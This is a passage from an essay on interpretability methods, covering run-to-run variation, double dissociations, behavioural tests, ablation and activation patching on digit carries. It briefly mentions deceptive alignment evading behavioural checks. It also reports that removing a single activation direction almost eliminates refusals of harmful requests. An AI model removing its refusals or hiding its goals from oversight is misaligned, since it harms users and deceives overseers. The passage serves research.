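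They found similar variation in ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m, which differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training data. The task was to complete sentences about two people, such as one in which John gives something to Mary. Accuracy was between 91% and 99% in every run. One attention head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

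The internal arrangement also changed during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on, but the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

These numbers show that an accurate description of the parts in one network may be wrong for another with the same scores. The runs may still have learned the same procedure, since several heads in one run could share work that a single head does in another. The numbers also depend on a cut-off, because a set counted as sufficient only if it carried the answer on more than 90% of prompts.

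### When one mechanism looks like two

The opposite mistake is to infer two mechanisms from a pattern that a single mechanism could produce. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have debated this problem for decades. If a patient can tell objects apart by touch but not by sight, the brain may have separate systems for the two tasks, or a single system may handle both, with the visual task more vulnerable to damage.

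In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient, with damage in a different place, who showed the reverse pattern. The combination is called a double dissociation. Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation* that it counts against the idea that one task is just more vulnerable to damage, because each task is spared in one patient and impaired in the other.

Two models that use the same mechanism could still have opposite gaps in their accuracy profiles, which can look like a double dissociation. In Wang and colleagues' tests on chains of three nines, Mistral-7B did much better when there was no carry, and Gemma-7B did much better when there was one. Both models could be using the same limited lookahead and guessing differently when it fails, so these results don't establish that passing on a carry and recognising its absence are separate skills, or that each model is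 weak in one of them.

In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut showed that a damaged network could produce a double dissociation without having a separate module for each task. He was studying deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse words with related meanings, such as "forest" and "tree". One patient read 55% of abstract words correctly and did worse on concrete ones, while another did better on concrete words. These opposite results might suggest that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

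Plaut's network pronounced words by first computing their meaning. It came from his work with Tim Shallice, which they had begun to describe in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991). In the network, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones. Every word used both the connections from spelling to meaning and a second set that corrected incomplete meanings. Damage to the first set mostly affected abstract words. Severe damage to the second mostly affected concrete words, because these relied more on the correction.

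Plaut also compared many networks that had the same amount of damage but had lost different connections, chosen at random. The effects varied, so a single damaged network could be misleading, and the same may be true of a single patient.

### Do dissociations still count as evidence?

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from such examples. The psychologist Nick Chater argues that double dissociation isn't a reliable general principle for discovering how the mind is organised, and that each case has to be judged individually, alongside other evidence.

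Davies accepts that a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate modules, but points out that no scientific evidence logically guarantees the theory that explains it. In his view, neuropsychologists look for the best available explanation. Networks like Plaut's add another explanation, which researchers have to compare with the others on all the evidence. A double dissociation still helps them choose between explanations, since it is hard to explain only by one task being harder than the other.

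This defence seems right for neural networks too, as long as the conclusion is modest. The dissociation in Plaut's network reflected a real difference between two sets of connections, but it would have been a mistake to call one set the module for concrete words and the other the module for abstract words. The same caution applies to Kruthoff's addition networks. The part that mattered most for digits without a carry helped to determine where a carry belonged, so it was not a module for digits without a carry.

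To compare patients, neuropsychologists also assume that all healthy minds have the same basic organisation. The ten Pythia runs suggest that this assumption is risky for networks, even when they share a design. Damaging two parts of the same network avoids the problem.

### The case for purely behavioural tests

Researchers can often tell mechanisms apart without looking inside a model. Cherep and colleagues argue that AI agents should be studied as scientists study animals, by observing their actions and changing their environment. In one of their examples, a simple controller that makes a simulated robot walk by repeating a fixed rhythm can score about as well as a trained controller that responds to its sensors. When the sensors become noisy, the trained controller does much worse, while the simple one keeps working because it doesn't use sensors.

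Tests of this kind work on models whose internals are secret, and they measure what users will experience. If two mechanisms gave the same answer to every question a model could receive, the difference might not matter to a user. But it is rarely possible to test every relevant condition. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures can miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal.

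A useful behavioural test for addition compares two sums that differ in a single carry, such as 2446 + 1553 = 3999 and 2446 + 1554 = 4000. Only the last digit of the second number changes, but the carry it creates passes through two columns that each sum to nine and changes the first digit of the answer. A researcher can require the model to get both first digits right for the pair to count as correct.

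| Procedure | First digits right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead that ignores the units, fixed default | 50% | 0% |
| Lookahead that ignores the units, coin flip | 50% | 25% |
| Noisy estimate of the carry | about 50% | about 25% |
| Full carrying | 100% | 100% |

Unlike ordinary accuracy on the same sums, scoring by pairs distinguishes the fixed default from the coin flip. Distinguishing the coin flip from the noisy estimate would still require testing sums further from the point where a carry begins, such as 249 + 159 in the earlier comparison.

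### Fixing the predictions first

A researcher with several candidate mechanisms should write down what each predicts before creating the new test questions. Otherwise it is too easy to choose the category or explanation that happens to fit.

He et al. measured this problem for claims about attention heads. They estimated the success rates of many sets of heads on the same 100 prompts and accepted a claim if any set passed the cut-off. They accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. The same problem arises when researchers pick out the most extreme of many categories.

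In another experiment, the researchers recorded in advance their claims about seven language models and how many tests they expected each claim to need. Using a method that limits the risk of accepting a false claim, they confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested. The number of tests fell within the predicted range for 89% of the confirmed claims.

A test may also fail to identify the right mechanism even when it is among the candidates. Avitan and Golan (2025) checked this for 20 image-recognition networks in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They adjusted each network to match people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. Then they used one network to generate artificial choices, refitted all 20 to these choices and checked which predicted them best. The network that had generated the choices came first less than 80% of the time, even with millions of examples.

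This is much better than the 5% expected by chance, but the networks could often imitate one another because the fitting procedure was so flexible. Explanations of carry errors can have the same weakness. If a researcher can freely adjust the amount of noise or the chance of guessing a carry, the explanation will fit many profiles, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. To measure how much weaker, the researcher could generate artificial answers from each candidate rule and see how often the analysis identifies the rule that produced them.

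### Changing the training or removing a part

Researchers can test an explanation of where a gap came from by changing the training, as in the experiments with extra carry chains and with inoculation. They can also change the network's design, as Zhong and colleagues did when they gradually varied the strength of attention from one of their two designs to the other. They found sharp switches between what they identified as pizza and clock algorithms. But a retrained network may have learned a new mechanism, so its success doesn't show how the original network worked.

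Ablation removes part of a trained network to test how its accuracy changes. If removing a part lowers accuracy on sums with a carry but not on matched sums without one, the network needs that part to handle carries. The part might hold the carry or supply information that another part uses to calculate it. If accuracy doesn't change, the removed part could still have a role that another part takes over in its absence.

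Both adding and removing a signal gives stronger evidence than removing it alone. In five language models, He and colleagues removed a single direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. The models had refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, but after the removal they refused at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The original refusal rates could not have shown that refusals depended on a single direction.

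### Moving a carry from one sum to another

Activation patching can test what information a part holds. Suppose a network writes its answer one digit at a time, and a researcher wants to know whether a certain internal state carries a 1 from the tens to the hundreds. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on 381 + 231 = 612, where the tens produce a carry. Save the state at one layer and position just before the network writes the first digit.
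2. Run the network on 341 + 231 = 572, where the tens don't produce a carry. Replace the state at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the first digit changes from 5 to 6.

Both sums have hundreds digits of 3 and 2, so adding a carry to the second sum should give a hundreds digit of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A researcher would repeat this with many pairs of sums, and at other layers and positions for comparison.

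A change to 6 could mean that the saved state contains either the carry or the finished digit, because 612 also begins with 6. Saving the state from 181 + 231 = 412 would distinguish these explanations, because the tens still produce a carry but the answer begins with 4.

| What the saved state contributes | State from 381 + 231 = 612 | State from 181 + 231 = 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 5 | 5 |
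| The carry | 6 | 6 |
| The finished first digit | 6 | 4 |

### Confounds inside the network

The choice of examples can affect a patching experiment as much as an accuracy profile. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* describes a small six-layer transformer that multiplies two four-digit numbers. With a space between the digits, the best network got 89% of answers entirely right, while one trained without spaces got 1%.

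Each digit of the answer depends on the sum of the digit products in its column and on the carry coming in, and the carry can be as large as 30. If the products add up to 47 and the carry is 5, the total is 52 and the network should write 2. If the carry is 10 instead, the total is 57 and the network should write 7.

The researchers patched states between multiplications with carries of 5 and 10. When they used the average state of a group with varying column sums, the digit changed as predicted only about 10% of the time, no better than chance. When they paired each multiplication with one that had the same or nearly the same column sum, the digit changed as predicted 85% to 95% of the time. Someone who tried only the first method could have concluded that the states didn't contain the carry.

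Matching may not explain the whole difference, because the first method used an average and the second used individual examples. Both figures also come from replacing the state at every layer, including the last. The last state alone determines the digit, so replacing it with one from a well-matched multiplication almost guarantees the predicted result.

Patching at earlier layers gives better evidence that the network uses the carry. For one middle column, replacing the state at the position just before the digit changed the answer as predicted 46% of the time after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Replacing the state at other positions had almost no effect from the third layer on.

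In the next column, by contrast, patching the position just before the digit had no effect until after the fifth layer, where it worked 15% of the time. After the third and fourth layers, the carry was at a neighbouring position, where patching worked 36% to 39% of the time. A researcher who tested only the position just before the digit would have missed most of the carry.

Matching the column sums also leaves open whether the patched state holds the carry alone or the column's total with the carry already added, since both would produce the same digit. The researchers point out that sources whose column sums end in a different digit would distinguish the two, as in the 412 example. The network's mistakes don't distinguish them, because nearly all its wrong digits were off by one, which could result from a small error in either the carry or how the network represents the digit.

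### How much evidence each claim needs

Some claims about a network's parts take far more interventions to test than others. A researcher can show that a certain pair of heads is enough to carry an answer by testing only that pair, but showing that no pair is enough means ruling out all of them, which took He and colleagues 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model.

The table gives the least evidence that would reasonably support each type of claim about carrying.

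| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The model fails on this kind of sum. | Enough typical sums of that kind, with correct marking, under the conditions the claim covers |
| The carry causes the failure. | Lower accuracy on sums with the carry than on sums without it that match in length, digits and familiarity |
| The model behaves like a limited lookahead. | Predictions fixed in advance that hold on new chains with and without a carry, and that rival rules don't share |
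| The model uses a limited lookahead. | The same, plus patching in which carry information from nearby columns changes the digit and information from more distant columns doesn't |
| The model fails because it saw too few such sums. | Retraining with more of them, followed by success on new sums that differ from the added ones |
| The network needs this component to carry. | Ablation that lowers accuracy on sums with a carry but not on matched sums without one |
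| This component carries the carry. | Patching before the last layer that changes the digit as predicted, including from sums whose own digits in that column differ |
| No other component can do so. | The same patching test on every other component |
| Networks of this design work this way. | The same internal result in several training runs |
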